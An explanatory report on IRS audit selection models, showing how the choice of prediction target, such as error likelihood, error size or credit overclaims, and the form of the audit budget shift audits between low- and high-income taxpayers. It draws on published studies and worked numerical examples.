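# Choosing what tax audit selection models optimize, and who gets audited as a result

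## How the IRS selects tax returns for audit

In a tax audit, the tax authority asks a taxpayer for evidence that the figures on a filed return are correct. No authority can examine every return, and since the 1970s the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models to help choose which ones to audit. An audit selection model scores each return, and the returns with the highest scores get priority. The score could measure the chance that a return contains an error, the amount of tax missing, or the amount of a benefit overclaimed. Changing this quantity, called the model's optimization target, changes who gets audited.

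### Self-reported tax and the shortage of audits

Income tax in the United States starts from the income, deductions and credits that taxpayers report on their annual returns. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study by academic economists and computer scientists with Treasury and IRS staff, reports that more than 95 percent of taxpayers use a paid preparer or guided software. Total underreporting is the correct tax minus the reported tax, whether the cause is omitted income, too large a deduction or a credit the taxpayer did not qualify for. It includes both evasion and honest mistakes in a complicated system. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of about $440 billion a year for the gap between tax owed and tax paid.

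Computers catch some errors without an audit. Employers and banks tell the IRS what they paid people, and the agency matches these reports against tax returns. It closed 987,460 matching cases in fiscal year 2025, about twice its number of audits, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). Other software corrects arithmetic and rejects plainly impossible claims. Many returns with the clearest evidence of error therefore never reach an auditor, and audit selection has to deal with less obvious cases.

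The IRS audited only 0.54 percent of individual returns for tax year 2014, the year used in much of the research. The official figure for tax year 2021 is 0.3 percent, and that is the latest year with a settled rate. The IRS normally has three years after a timely filing to assess more tax, and its *Examination coverage and recommended additional tax after examination* explains that rates for newer years keep rising as it opens more audits. Over the longer term, the audit rate has fallen along with staffing. The agency had 13,879 revenue agents in fiscal year 2010 and 8,526 in 2019, while the number of returns grew. The decline has probably not ended, since the Treasury's inspector general found that new audits of individuals fell 30 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, a year of heavy staff losses, as reported in CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*.

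### The Earned Income Tax Credit and its child rules

A large share of these few audits goes to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. An ordinary tax credit can reduce the tax a person owes to zero but no further. The EITC is refundable, so the government pays the person any credit left over. Someone who owes $500 and qualifies for a $3,000 credit receives $2,500.

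The amount of the earned income tax credit (EITC) depends on earnings and the number of children. The credit is a fixed percentage of earnings up to a maximum, stays at that maximum over a range of incomes, then shrinks to zero as income rises further. Tax Policy Center's *What is the earned income tax credit?* gives the 2026 maximum as $664 for a worker with no children, $4,427 for a family with one child, and $8,231 for a family with three or more. According to the IRS, the credit for an unmarried parent of one child runs out at an income of $51,593. In 2014, the maximum credit was $6,143, and about 19 percent of taxpayers claimed the EITC, for an average of $2,122.

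This design allows two kinds of mistake, which can occur on the same return. A claimant may report the wrong income. In the range where the credit shrinks as income rises, leaving out business income both lowers the tax and raises the credit. A claimant may also count a child who does not qualify, which can add thousands of dollars to the credit because the credit for childless workers is so small.

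Under IRS rules, a qualifying child must meet tests of relationship, residence and age. The child must be the claimant's son, daughter, stepchild, adopted or foster child, sibling, half-sibling or step-sibling, or a descendant of one of these, such as a grandchild, niece or nephew. The child must have lived in the claimant's home in the United States for more than half the tax year. At the end of the year, the child must be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student, and must also be younger than the claimant. A child who is permanently and totally disabled can be any age. The child also needs a valid Social Security number and generally must not have filed a joint return with a spouse.

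Only one person can claim a given child. If two separated parents both claim the same child, the claim goes to the parent the child lived with longer. If the time was equal, it goes to the parent with the higher income. A parent who claims the child takes priority over an aunt or grandmother in the same home.

Residence is the hardest of these tests to verify. Birth records can establish a child's age, but the IRS receives no administrative data that can verify where a child lived for most of the year, as the Tax Policy Center points out. An IRS study of returns for 2006 to 2008 found that the largest source of EITC error was claims for children who did not qualify. Elzayn and colleagues put the share of EITC payments that are improper at around 25 percent, which includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

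Official concern about such payments and a 1997 political deal over the credit's funding help explain why EITC claimants are audited more than most taxpayers. For tax year 2021, they filed 20 percent of individual returns and received about 44 percent of the audits, according to the Data Book. Their audit rate was 0.7 percent, down from 1.0 percent a year earlier. Part of that drop came from a rise in claims, from 26 million to 32 million, after Congress expanded the credit for childless workers for 2021 only.

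### Audits by mail and in person

The IRS conducts audits in two main ways. In a correspondence audit, it writes to the taxpayer to ask for documents about one or a few items. In a field or office audit, an IRS employee meets the taxpayer, in person or by video, and can look into more complicated matters. Correspondence audits cost the agency far less. They made up 81 percent of all audits closed in fiscal year 2025, including those of businesses, and produced $7.7 billion in recommended additional tax, while the 19 percent done in the field produced $19.1 billion. The correspondence share was even higher among EITC claimants, at 94 percent of their audits for 2014.

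In a pre-refund audit, the IRS holds the disputed money until the case is over, whereas in a post-refund audit it must recover any money it should not have paid. About two thirds of EITC audits for 2014 were pre-refund.

Suppose a woman who cleans offices files her return in late January and claims the EITC for her ten-year-old nephew, who lives with her. By law, the IRS cannot release a refund that includes the EITC before February 15. In the meantime, its software selects her return, and she receives a CP75 notice. The notice tells her which items the IRS is examining and that it is holding part of her refund, according to *Notice CP75 Series*, a guide from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organization inside the IRS.

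She now has to prove each point with copies of documents. The IRS suggests school records that show her name, the boy's address and dates covering more than half the tax year. One semester may not be enough. If he were too young for school, she could send medical records or a statement from a daycare provider. She also has to document how they are related. Because he is under 19, she does not have to prove he is a student. A sample of a closely related notice, published by the tax-defense firm TaxAudit, gives the recipient 30 days to answer, though she can call to request more time.

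If she replies, the review takes at least another 30 days. The examiner may ask for more proof, accept the return, or propose changes. If the examiner accepts her proof, she normally gets the refund within eight weeks, as long as she has no other debts the IRS must collect. If she can prove only part of her case, she receives a report with a corrected refund. If she disagrees, she can go to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals or the U.S. Tax Court.

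If the IRS receives no reply, it sends a report proposing to disallow the credit, and then a formal notice of deficiency. Unless she contests it, she loses the money, whether or not the boy lived with her. Almost 38 percent of the nearly 260,000 EITC audits that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2022 ended with no response from the taxpayer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *EITC Audits*. In another 25 percent, the taxpayer took part but neither agreed with the result nor appealed. Nearly 18 percent ended with no change to the return. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the service, suspects that many taxpayers in the first two groups had trouble with notices, paperwork and deadlines, and may have been eligible for the credit.

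### How the IRS scores returns

The IRS uses many methods to select tax returns for audit. Its division for small businesses and the self-employed alone used more than 30, according to a 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These methods drew on seven sources, including referrals, computer filters and returns connected to an ongoing audit. Two scoring systems matter most for this report.

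The older is the discriminant function, or DIF. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) describes it as an automated system for scoring individual returns, one of several sources the IRS draws on to find returns where an audit is likely to change the tax. The exact formulas are secret, but Black and colleagues report that the agency's basic approach has historically been a form of linear discriminant analysis. This technique starts from two groups of past returns whose outcomes are known, for example those with a significant error and those without. It then finds a weight for each item on the return so that the weighted sum,

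score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

separates the two groups as well as possible. Here the x's are figures from the return, such as income or deductions, and the w's are the weights. A new return gets its score from the same sum.

The score depends on the past returns used to set its weights, and those returns can be old. According to an IRS paper, the agency based the formulas for a related score for unreported income on research audits of tax year 1974 returns, which it later replaced with audits of 1985 returns. In 1998, an IRS research office asked for the formulas to be updated with newer data.

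For EITC claimants, the more important system is the Dependent Database (DDb). It combines fixed rules with risk scores, and besides the return it uses birth records from the Social Security Administration, child custody decisions from the states, and data on prisoners. In the cleaner's case, a custody record that places her nephew with someone else could count against her claim, though he may not have lived where the custody order said he should.

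When a program selects on total noncompliance, an IRS examiner typically reviews the top-ranked returns and picks out the issues worth pursuing. DDb software selects returns without human review, and it accounted for about three quarters of audited EITC returns for tax year 2014. GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015) counted more than 516,000 DDb audits in 2014, some 59 percent of all audits by the Wage and Investment division, which handles most EITC claims. The division sets the size of its audit workload in advance. It then starts with the highest risk scores and works down until it has filled the quota, according to FedScoop, a government technology news outlet. Whether a return is audited therefore depends more on its rank than on its score alone.

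The IRS keeps the cutoffs and the most heavily weighted features in both systems confidential so that taxpayers cannot shape their returns to avoid selection. It gave some of Elzayn's team access to its selection processes on condition that they not publish such details, so outsiders can study the system's results but cannot rebuild it. The government has said that neither race nor place of residence is an input, and the IRS does not collect data on race. Elzayn and colleagues nonetheless estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

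### Random audits and the selective labels problem

Nearly all IRS audits are operational audits, which the agency opens because a return looks risky or because a tip or rule points to it. The rest, about 2 percent of audited returns for tax year 2014, come from the National Research Program (NRP), which selects returns at random. NRP auditors examine each return almost line by line because the program's purpose is to learn how much error exists in the population. The IRS stratifies the sample by dividing taxpayers into groups and drawing from each group at its own rate, then uses weights to restore the true proportions.

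The random audits matter because the operational audits are flawed as training data. The IRS learns the true error on a return only if it audits that return, and it does not choose operational audits at random. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome a model is supposed to learn to predict.

Suppose 1,000 returns each include a claim for a child by an aunt or uncle, and 200 of the claims are wrong. The IRS audits only the 100 returns where a custody record conflicts with the claim, and finds 70 errors. A model trained on those audits will learn that claims by aunts and uncles are wrong 70 percent of the time. The true rate is 20 percent overall and about 14 percent among returns without a conflict. Including custody records in the model would not correct this, because every return in its training data has a conflict. The model estimates the expected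 error given a return's features and the IRS's decision to audit it, but selecting returns for audit requires the expected error given the features alone.

A model can also underestimate errors on types of returns that the IRS rarely audits, because few of those errors enter the data it learns from. When the IRS uses the model's scores to choose the next year's audits, it again audits few of those returns, and the gap in the data persists.

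Even audited returns can be poorly labeled. A mail audit about where a nephew lived may not examine his aunt's cleaning income, so a result of "no change" does not mean that the whole return was correct. When a taxpayer never answers, the IRS records an adjustment even though nobody has established an error. The GAO warned in 2024 that because the Wage and Investment division uses past results to plan future audits, it could focus on the types of returns whose filers tend not to reply instead of those with confirmed noncompliance.

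Random selection removes the first of these problems, and line-by-line examination reduces the second. Both Black and colleagues and Elzayn and colleagues therefore built their experimental models on NRP data, pooling roughly 72,000 random audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. The drawback is a small sample, between about 13,500 and 15,500 audits a year. NRP auditors also don't find everything. Black and colleagues cite earlier research in which these audits understated evasion by people with high incomes, so a model trained on them may still give too little weight to errors on those people's returns.

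## What a selection model can be asked to maximize

An audit selection model learns from past audits. For each audit, its designers have the figures on the return and the auditor's findings, and they must choose one number from those findings for the model to predict.

Elzayn and colleagues treat audit selection as partly a problem of predicting where an audit would find an error, and partly a policy decision about which errors the agency should look for. Better data and algorithms help with the prediction, but the agency still has to make the policy decision, because two agencies with the same data and different goals should audit different people.

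### Five targets

Let x be everything the tax authority knows about a return when it decides whether to audit, and let U be total underreporting, the correct tax minus the reported tax. If the taxpayer reported too much, U is negative and an accurate audit lowers the tax. The credit overclaim, R, is the part of U that comes from refundable credits, and c is the expected cost of the audit to the authority. Nobody knows U or R until the audit is over, so every target is an estimate based on x.

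The simplest target is the probability of an error:

p = Pr(U > t | x).

The threshold t excludes trivial errors. Black and colleagues set it at $200, and Elzayn and colleagues at $100. A model that predicts p is a classification model, and it ranks first the returns most likely to contain an error above t, regardless of the error's size.

Ranking by p also minimizes the expected no-change rate, because that rate is one minus the average p of the selected returns. The no-change rate is the share of audits that find no error above the threshold. An authority that wants to leave honest taxpayers alone has good reason to choose this target, since a no-change audit takes up the authority's and the taxpayer's time and recovers nothing.

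A regression model predicts dollars instead. Its usual target is the expected adjustment,

E[U | x],

which is the average underreporting among returns that look like this one. If small errors and overpayments are rare enough to ignore, it is roughly p multiplied by the average size of an error when there is one. A return can therefore rank high even if the audit may well find nothing, as long as the possible error is large. For a fixed number of audits, this ranking finds the most missing tax.

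Both targets count every kind of error. An agency that cares mainly about improper benefit payments could rank returns by the expected credit overclaim,

E[R | x].

Elzayn and colleagues measure R by adding up overclaims of three refundable credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and the American Opportunity Tax Credit, which helps with college costs. The White House budget office lists all three as high-priority programs because they are prone to large improper payments. The returns ranked highest by R have large credits and doubtful eligibility. R can never exceed the credits the taxpayer claimed, but there is no such limit on the tax someone can avoid by leaving out income.

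The last two targets include the cost of the audit. One subtracts it and the other divides by it:

E[U | x] − c and E[U | x] / c.

Subtracting an audit's cost from the revenue it should recover barely affects a large case's rank, because an audit that costs thousands of dollars still ranks high if it should recover tens of thousands. Dividing the revenue by the cost favors cheap audits, even those that recover little. Black and colleagues subtract the cost before dividing by it, which lowers every ratio by one and doesn't change the ranking.

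### Four invented returns

The four returns in this table are invented. The audit costs for A and B are close to the averages Elzayn and colleagues calculated for EITC returns without and with substantial business income, respectively.

| Return | Probability of change | Expected adjustment | Credit part | Audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doubtful child claim | 0.90 | $5,000 | $4,800 | $25 |
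| B: EITC claim with business income | 0.80 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $370 |
| C: high-income return | 0.55 | $40,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| D: small, near-certain error | 0.95 | $600 | $0 | $25 |

Return A could be the cleaner's claim for her nephew. Return B might come from a self-employed plumber who underreported his income, which lowered his tax by $8,000 and raised his credit by $2,000. The four returns rank as follows under each target, with scores in parentheses.

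| Target | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | D (0.95) | A (0.90) | B (0.80) | C (0.55) |
| Expected adjustment | C ($40,000) | B ($10,000) | A ($5,000) | D ($600) |
| Expected credit overclaim | A ($4,800) | B ($2,000) | C and D tied ($0) | C and D tied ($0) |
| Adjustment minus cost | C ($36,000) | B ($9,630) | A ($4,975) | D ($575) |
| Adjustment per dollar of cost | A ($200) | B ($27) | D ($24) | C ($10) |

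If the authority could do only one audit, it would choose A, C or D, depending on which of the five targets it used, and never the plumber. If it could do two, it would audit the plumber under every target except probability.

D's probability is five percentage points higher than A's, but its error is far smaller. If an audit that changes nothing counts as zero, the average error when there is one is about $630 for D ($600 divided by 0.95), about $5,600 for A, and nearly $73,000 for C. Raising the threshold t can make the ranking partly reflect these differences. If the designers raised t to $1,000 and D's error were always close to $630, D would drop to the bottom of the list and A would lead.

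The probability target would also ignore the size of errors even if predictions were perfect. For an oracle, a selector that already knows the true error on every return, every p would be one or zero, so a $250 error would tie with a $73,000 error. In practice, the target ranks wrong returns by the probability of error the model assigns them. Black and colleagues point out that this can move audits toward people with lower incomes simply because their errors are easier to predict.

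### Two separate choices

The first three targets combine two decisions. One is whether to rank by the likelihood of an error or by its size. The other is which errors count. Together they give four possible targets:

| | All underreported tax | Credit overclaims only |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Pr(U > t \| x) | Pr(R > t \| x) |
| Size | E[U \| x] | E[R \| x] |

Return D comes first if the authority ranks by the likelihood of any error, but last if it ranks by the likelihood of a credit error, because D's error doesn't involve credits. In the bottom row, C also falls from first to last. In both cases the authority has changed only which errors count, not whether it ranks by likelihood or by size.

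People arguing about tax enforcement can easily confuse the two decisions. Someone who wants the IRS to "go after the big money" is asking it to select returns by the size of the error instead of its likelihood. If the agency did that but still looked only at credits, it would audit the largest credit overclaims and continue to miss C. Someone who objects to the focus on credits is asking for a move from the right-hand column to the left, which the agency could make while still preferring small, certain errors to large, doubtful ones.

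Elzayn and colleagues trained models for all four combinations and found that the effect of one decision can depend on the other. Switching from size to likelihood raised the audit rate of Black EITC claimants relative to others when all underreporting counted, but lowered it when only credit overclaims counted.

### Count budgets and dollar budgets

A ranking decides who comes first, and the budget decides how far down the list the authority can go. It can take two forms. Under a count budget, the authority may make K audits, whatever they cost:

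choose the returns to maximize the sum of E[U | x], with at most K audits.

Cost appears nowhere in this problem, so the best choice is the K returns with the highest expected adjustments. The IRS division that handles most EITC claims works with something close to a count budget, since it sets the size of its audit workload in advance. Under a dollar budget, the authority may spend M dollars on as many audits as that will buy:

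choose the returns to maximize the sum of E[U | x], with a total cost of at most M.

Suppose M is $4,000. That pays for one audit like C, which should bring in $40,000, or 160 audits like A, which should bring in $800,000 if that many such returns exist. Ten audits like B would cost $3,700 and find $100,000, while 160 like D would find $96,000. Although C has the largest expected adjustment of the four, it is the worst use of the money.

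If the authority instead has a count budget of 160 audits, it still finds $800,000 by auditing only returns like A, but it finds $6.4 million by auditing only returns like C. Subtracting the $640,000 cost of the audits of returns like C leaves $5.76 million. Changing only the form of the budget, with the same returns and predictions, has reversed the choice between a doubtful child claim and a high-income return.

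Black and colleagues show that the dollar-budget problem is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing the most valuable load for a bag with a weight limit. If the items can be divided, the best choice is to pack them in order of value per unit of weight. For audits, that means ranking returns by adjustment per dollar of cost and auditing down the list until the money runs out. If there were only 40 returns like A, the authority would audit all of them for $1,000, then eight like B for $2,960, then one like D for $25. It would expect to find $280,600 in adjustments and have $15 left over.

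An authority cannot audit a fraction of a return, and this matters when its budget is tiny. If the four returns in the table were the only ones in the country, the per-dollar ranking would start with A, B and D, which together cost $420 and should yield $15,600. The remaining $3,580 would not cover C, so it would be better to ignore the ranking and spend the whole $4,000 on C. The problem matters less when each audit is a small part of the budget, as it is for a national tax agency. Black and colleagues allow fractions in their calculations, partly because each return in their sample represents many taxpayers.

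The per-dollar ranking makes sense only because the audit budget is limited. With another $420, the authority could audit all four returns and expect $55,600. If it could always get funding for an audit whose expected adjustment exceeds its cost, it would do every such audit and would not need to rank returns by ratio.

Neither kind of budget describes a real agency exactly. Black and colleagues note that the number of auditors with a given level of expertise may be a tighter limit than money, at least in the short term. An examiner who checks school records by mail may not be able to take over a complicated investment case. In an agency with a fixed mail staff and a fixed field staff, A would compete with D for examiners' time but hardly at all with C.

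Black and colleagues first set the number of audits at 0.644 percent of taxpayers, then instead set a budget of $125 million, and the income levels of the people selected changed sharply. Their cost figure covers examiners' time but not what an audit costs the taxpayer. All five targets here also leave out the taxpayer's costs, as well as the errors that the threat of an audit prevents.

### Predicting health care spending instead of illness

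Both tax studies drew on earlier research into how the choice of what to predict affects who is selected. Elzayn and colleagues describe an example from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals and insurers used to find patients for "high-risk care management", a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

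The researchers obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. Doctors were asked to consider the program for patients from the 55th percentile up. The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did not use race.

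The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The score was a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed a similar gap, so it did not come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

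Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how much care Black patients needed. All of the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care.

To measure the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data. The models differed only in whether they predicted total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers then looked at the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients in the remaining third.

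| Model predicts | Share of all costs in top group | Share of active chronic conditions in top group | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. The researchers consider the three models to predict about equally well, though the drop from 16.5 to 12.1 percent would matter to a hospital interested only in costs.

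The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It did this by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, so the 26.7 percent figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

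Doctors' judgment did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index combining health and cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

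The parallel with tax audits is only partial. The health programs were meant to reach people with the greatest medical needs, and spending was a poor substitute for need. A tax agency that ranks returns by credit overclaims may be measuring exactly what it wants to find, in which case the disagreement is about whether overclaims are the right target. A problem much like the medical one does arise with the adjustments that the IRS records when taxpayers never reply, since a model trained on them partly predicts who will fail to answer a letter.

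### How a target gets chosen

The health software's designers had a sensible reason to predict cost, since insurance claims record it well and the programs were partly meant to save money. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a large American internet company, given a false name in the paper, making this kind of choice. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working on its data science team.

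One of the company's businesses sold car dealers the contact details of people who had poor credit and wanted a car loan. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team had too little data to predict that. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Someone then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, and the team came to define "quality" as a credit score above 500.

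Many of the known scores fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff. The models did barely better than chance on those cases, and the company halted the project two months later. No customer was affected, so the study provides evidence about how people choose targets but not about the harm a target can do.

Passi and Barocas observed that the staff never explicitly discussed the ethics of their choices, although each version would have treated borrowers differently. Predicting dealers' decisions would have given almost everyone some chance of a match, but it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The 500 cutoff would have excluded everyone below it, but might have brought dealers some customers they would otherwise have overlooked. The staff chose on the basis of data, cost and convenience. A tax agency faces similar pressures, because narrow mail audits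 supply most of its records.

The paper also explains why a target can be unfair even if the model is never given race or sex. The target quantity may be more common in one group than in another, harder to predict for some people from the available data, or recorded less accurately for some people, as crime is in arrest records. Inaccurate records are especially hard to detect because designers usually test the model on data with the same errors, so it appears to work well.

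### Later work on choosing targets

Since 2019, researchers have tried to turn these observations into methods. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) proposes that designers test several candidate targets for bias before committing to one. Models with different targets can be about equally useful for the same task. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) offers a way to measure how much freedom this gives designers when resources are limited, and uses partly synthetic data to explore whether they could use that freedom to make selection fairer.

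A better target does not remove every bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyzes models that score applications from men and women, assuming that errors in the training labels depend only on the applicant's sex. Those errors cause part of the models' bias, but a model can be biased even if its labels are correct. Statistical repairs are also limited, since the methods proposed for correcting unfair labels rely on simplifying assumptions, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes.

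Missing outcomes make it harder to compare targets. In the medical example, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats illness and the cost of care as two parts of a single outcome, which the data may not record for everyone. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), designers rarely have a measure of the outcome they care about or a representative sample of the people they will apply the model to.

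The IRS is better placed than most organizations to compare targets because its random research audits record how much of each error came from credits, income or deductions. Researchers can train one model for each target on the same returns and compare the people each would select.

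## Likelihood of an error or size of the error: effects by income

Black and colleagues trained some models to predict the likelihood of an error and others to predict its size, then compared the incomes of the people each model would select. They were studying vertical equity, the principle that a policy should account appropriately for relevant differences between people, as when tax rates rise with income. Most research on fair algorithms deals with horizontal equity, which means treating similar people alike.

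Vertical equity does not determine how audit rates should vary with income. If the aim is to find errors, audit rates should follow the pattern of errors across incomes. If the main concern is the harm an audit does, the IRS might audit people with low incomes less, even when their returns are wrong, since a frozen refund can leave them unable to pay the rent. Black and colleagues used two criteria: monotonicity, which requires that the audit rate never fall as income rises, and how closely a model's audits match, at each income level, those of an oracle that picks the largest true errors. They acknowledge that neither rests on a full analysis of what audits cost and achieve.

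### Where the errors were and where the audits went

In the random audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, the share of returns with an error over $200 rose fairly steadily with income. The average adjustment was highest in the top tenth of taxpayers, who reported about $127,000 or more. In its ordinary audits after 2010, however, the IRS selected people in the second to fourth income tenths ($6,700 to $26,000) at a higher rate than people in any tenth above them. By 2014, the lowest earners had a higher audit rate than everyone except people with incomes near $1 million.

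Part of the reason is that audits of top earners had become rare. The IRS audited about 8 percent of people earning $1 million to $5 million in 2010, and 2.2 percent in 2016. The high rate at the bottom came from audits of EITC claimants. Among people with very low incomes, the 2014 audit rate peaked at about 1.2 percent. Excluding audits that dealt only with EITC eligibility lowers that to about 0.7 percent, and excluding all EITC claimants with less than $25,000 of business income almost eliminates the peak.

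The researchers wanted to know whether the choice of model could have produced this mismatch, and whether a better model would reduce it.

### The experiment

The researchers trained their models on three quarters of the 71,900 random audits and computed the results on the remaining quarter. Each model scored those returns, and the researchers selected the top 0.644 percent, the average audit rate for those years. That rate equals about 1.1 million audits a year across the whole population. Taxpayers were sorted by reported income before losses.

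One model was linear discriminant analysis, the weighted-sum method that approximates the IRS's historical approach. The others used decision trees, which sort returns through a series of yes-or-no questions about the figures on them. A random forest averages many trees, while gradient boosting builds them one after another so that each corrects some of the prediction errors left by the earlier ones. Trees are more flexible than a weighted sum because they can pick up combinations of figures that it misses, and they can predict either the probability of an error over $200 or the size of the error in dollars.

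| Model | Predicts | Underreporting found per year | No-change rate | Audits shared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Likelihood | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest classifier | Likelihood | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting classifier | Likelihood | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | 0% |
| Random forest regression | Size | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 23% |
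| Gradient boosting regression | Size | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | 22% |
| Oracle | Knows the true size | $29.40 billion | 0% | 100% |

Only 3.5 percent of the random forest classifier's audits found nothing, compared with 12.8 percent for the older method. But it found half as much money per audit, about $2,700 instead of $5,400. The classifier mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and almost nobody in the top fifth. Of the people whose returns were wrong, it selected 5.6 percent of those reporting $26,000 to $36,000, 0.2 percent of those reporting $86,000 to $126,000, and essentially none above that.

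With linear discriminant analysis, by contrast, the audit rate rose with income, roughly as the oracle's did. The same was true of logistic regression, another simple classifier, which found $5.42 billion. This makes it unlikely that the IRS's traditional scoring formula caused the high audit rates among low-income taxpayers. Black and colleagues suspect other policy and modeling choices, and the automated EITC program described earlier is an obvious candidate. Their result also means that an agency could unintentionally shift audits away from high-income taxpayers by replacing an old formula with a more accurate classifier.

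Training the random forest to predict the size of the error in dollars, rather than its likelihood, more than tripled the money its audits found. Its audit rate then rose with income almost as the oracle's did, and nearly a quarter of its audits were also among the oracle's. It still found only about a third of the oracle's total, so many large errors remained hard to predict.

The drawback of the random forest regression was that more of its audits were no-change audits, which find no significant error. At 1.1 million audits a year, it would conduct about 262,000 of these, compared with about 39,000 for the classifier. Switching from the classifier to the regression would bring in roughly $32,000 for each additional no-change audit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agency gives to leaving honest taxpayers alone. Gradient boosting regression found almost as much money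 as the random forest, with about 37,000 fewer no-change audits.

Some people who look poor on their returns have left out most of what they earned, so the pattern looks different when people are ranked by income as corrected by auditors. The oracle selected about 2 percent of the top tenth by reported income, but about 4.5 percent of the top tenth by corrected income. The differences between the models were much the same under either ranking.

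### Why a likelihood target favors lower incomes

A classifier can rank high-income returns low even if they are wrong more often. Black and colleagues' explanation is that errors on lower-income returns are easier to predict, so those returns can take the top ranks even when the group's overall error rate is fairly low.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 low-income returns and 500 of 1,000 high-income returns contain errors. Among the low-income returns, the model can identify 100 with conflicting claims for a child, of which 96 are wrong. The high-income returns contain no signal that clear, so the model gives each one a 40 to 60 percent probability of error. If the agency can conduct only 100 audits, the classifier would assign all of them to the low-income group. But if errors average $2,500 in that group and $20,000 in the other, the expected adjustment is $2,400 for a return with a conflicting child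 claim and $12,000 for a high-income return with a 60 percent chance of error. A regression model would therefore select the high-income returns first, even though about 40 percent of those audits would find no error.

A second study of IRS data supports the idea that predictions are less certain at high incomes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) simulated audit selection using random audits from 2006 to 2014. One method gave extra priority to returns on which the trees in a random forest disagreed most. It selected people with higher incomes than those selected by an ordinary regression forest, but found no more money. The paper suggests that the data contain too few high-income returns, that random audits measure those returns poorly, or that the models lack information needed to judge them.

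Raising the error threshold brings the two targets closer together, but not steadily. When Black and colleagues raised it from $200 to $1,000, the incomes of those selected hardly changed. At $5,000, the random forest classifier's selections shifted further toward low incomes. They shifted almost entirely to high incomes only at $10,000, where the classifier found $10.1 billion, about as much as regression. One possible reason for the result at $5,000 is that losing the largest EITC, a little over $6,000 at the time, could produce an error above $5,000 but rarely one above $10,000.

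The no-change rate at the $10,000 threshold was 64.1 percent. The paper's formula counts an audit as "no change" if the error is below the model's threshold, so this figure may include many audits that found errors of several thousand dollars.

The choice between classification and regression can matter much less in other settings. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two for finding people likely to remain unemployed for a long time, and reports very similar results. Its classifier predicted whether someone would be among those unemployed longest, so the category already took length of unemployment into account. A $200 cutoff for tax errors, by contrast, groups errors just over $200 with much larger ones. The harm in the tax experiment therefore came less from using classification than from setting the cutoff so low.

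### Repairing the classifier with fairness rules

An agency might prefer to keep its classifier, which has a low no-change rate, and add a rule to correct the income pattern. Black and colleagues applied four such rules to the random forest classifier, treating each tenth of the income distribution as a group.

| Rule | What it requires | Underreporting found | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
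| Equal audit rates (demographic parity) | Everyone has the same chance of an audit, whatever their income group | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Equal true positive rates | People with errors over $200 have the same chance in every group | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalized odds | The previous rule, plus an equal chance in every group for people without such errors | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Monotonicity | The audit rate may not fall from one group to the next as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |

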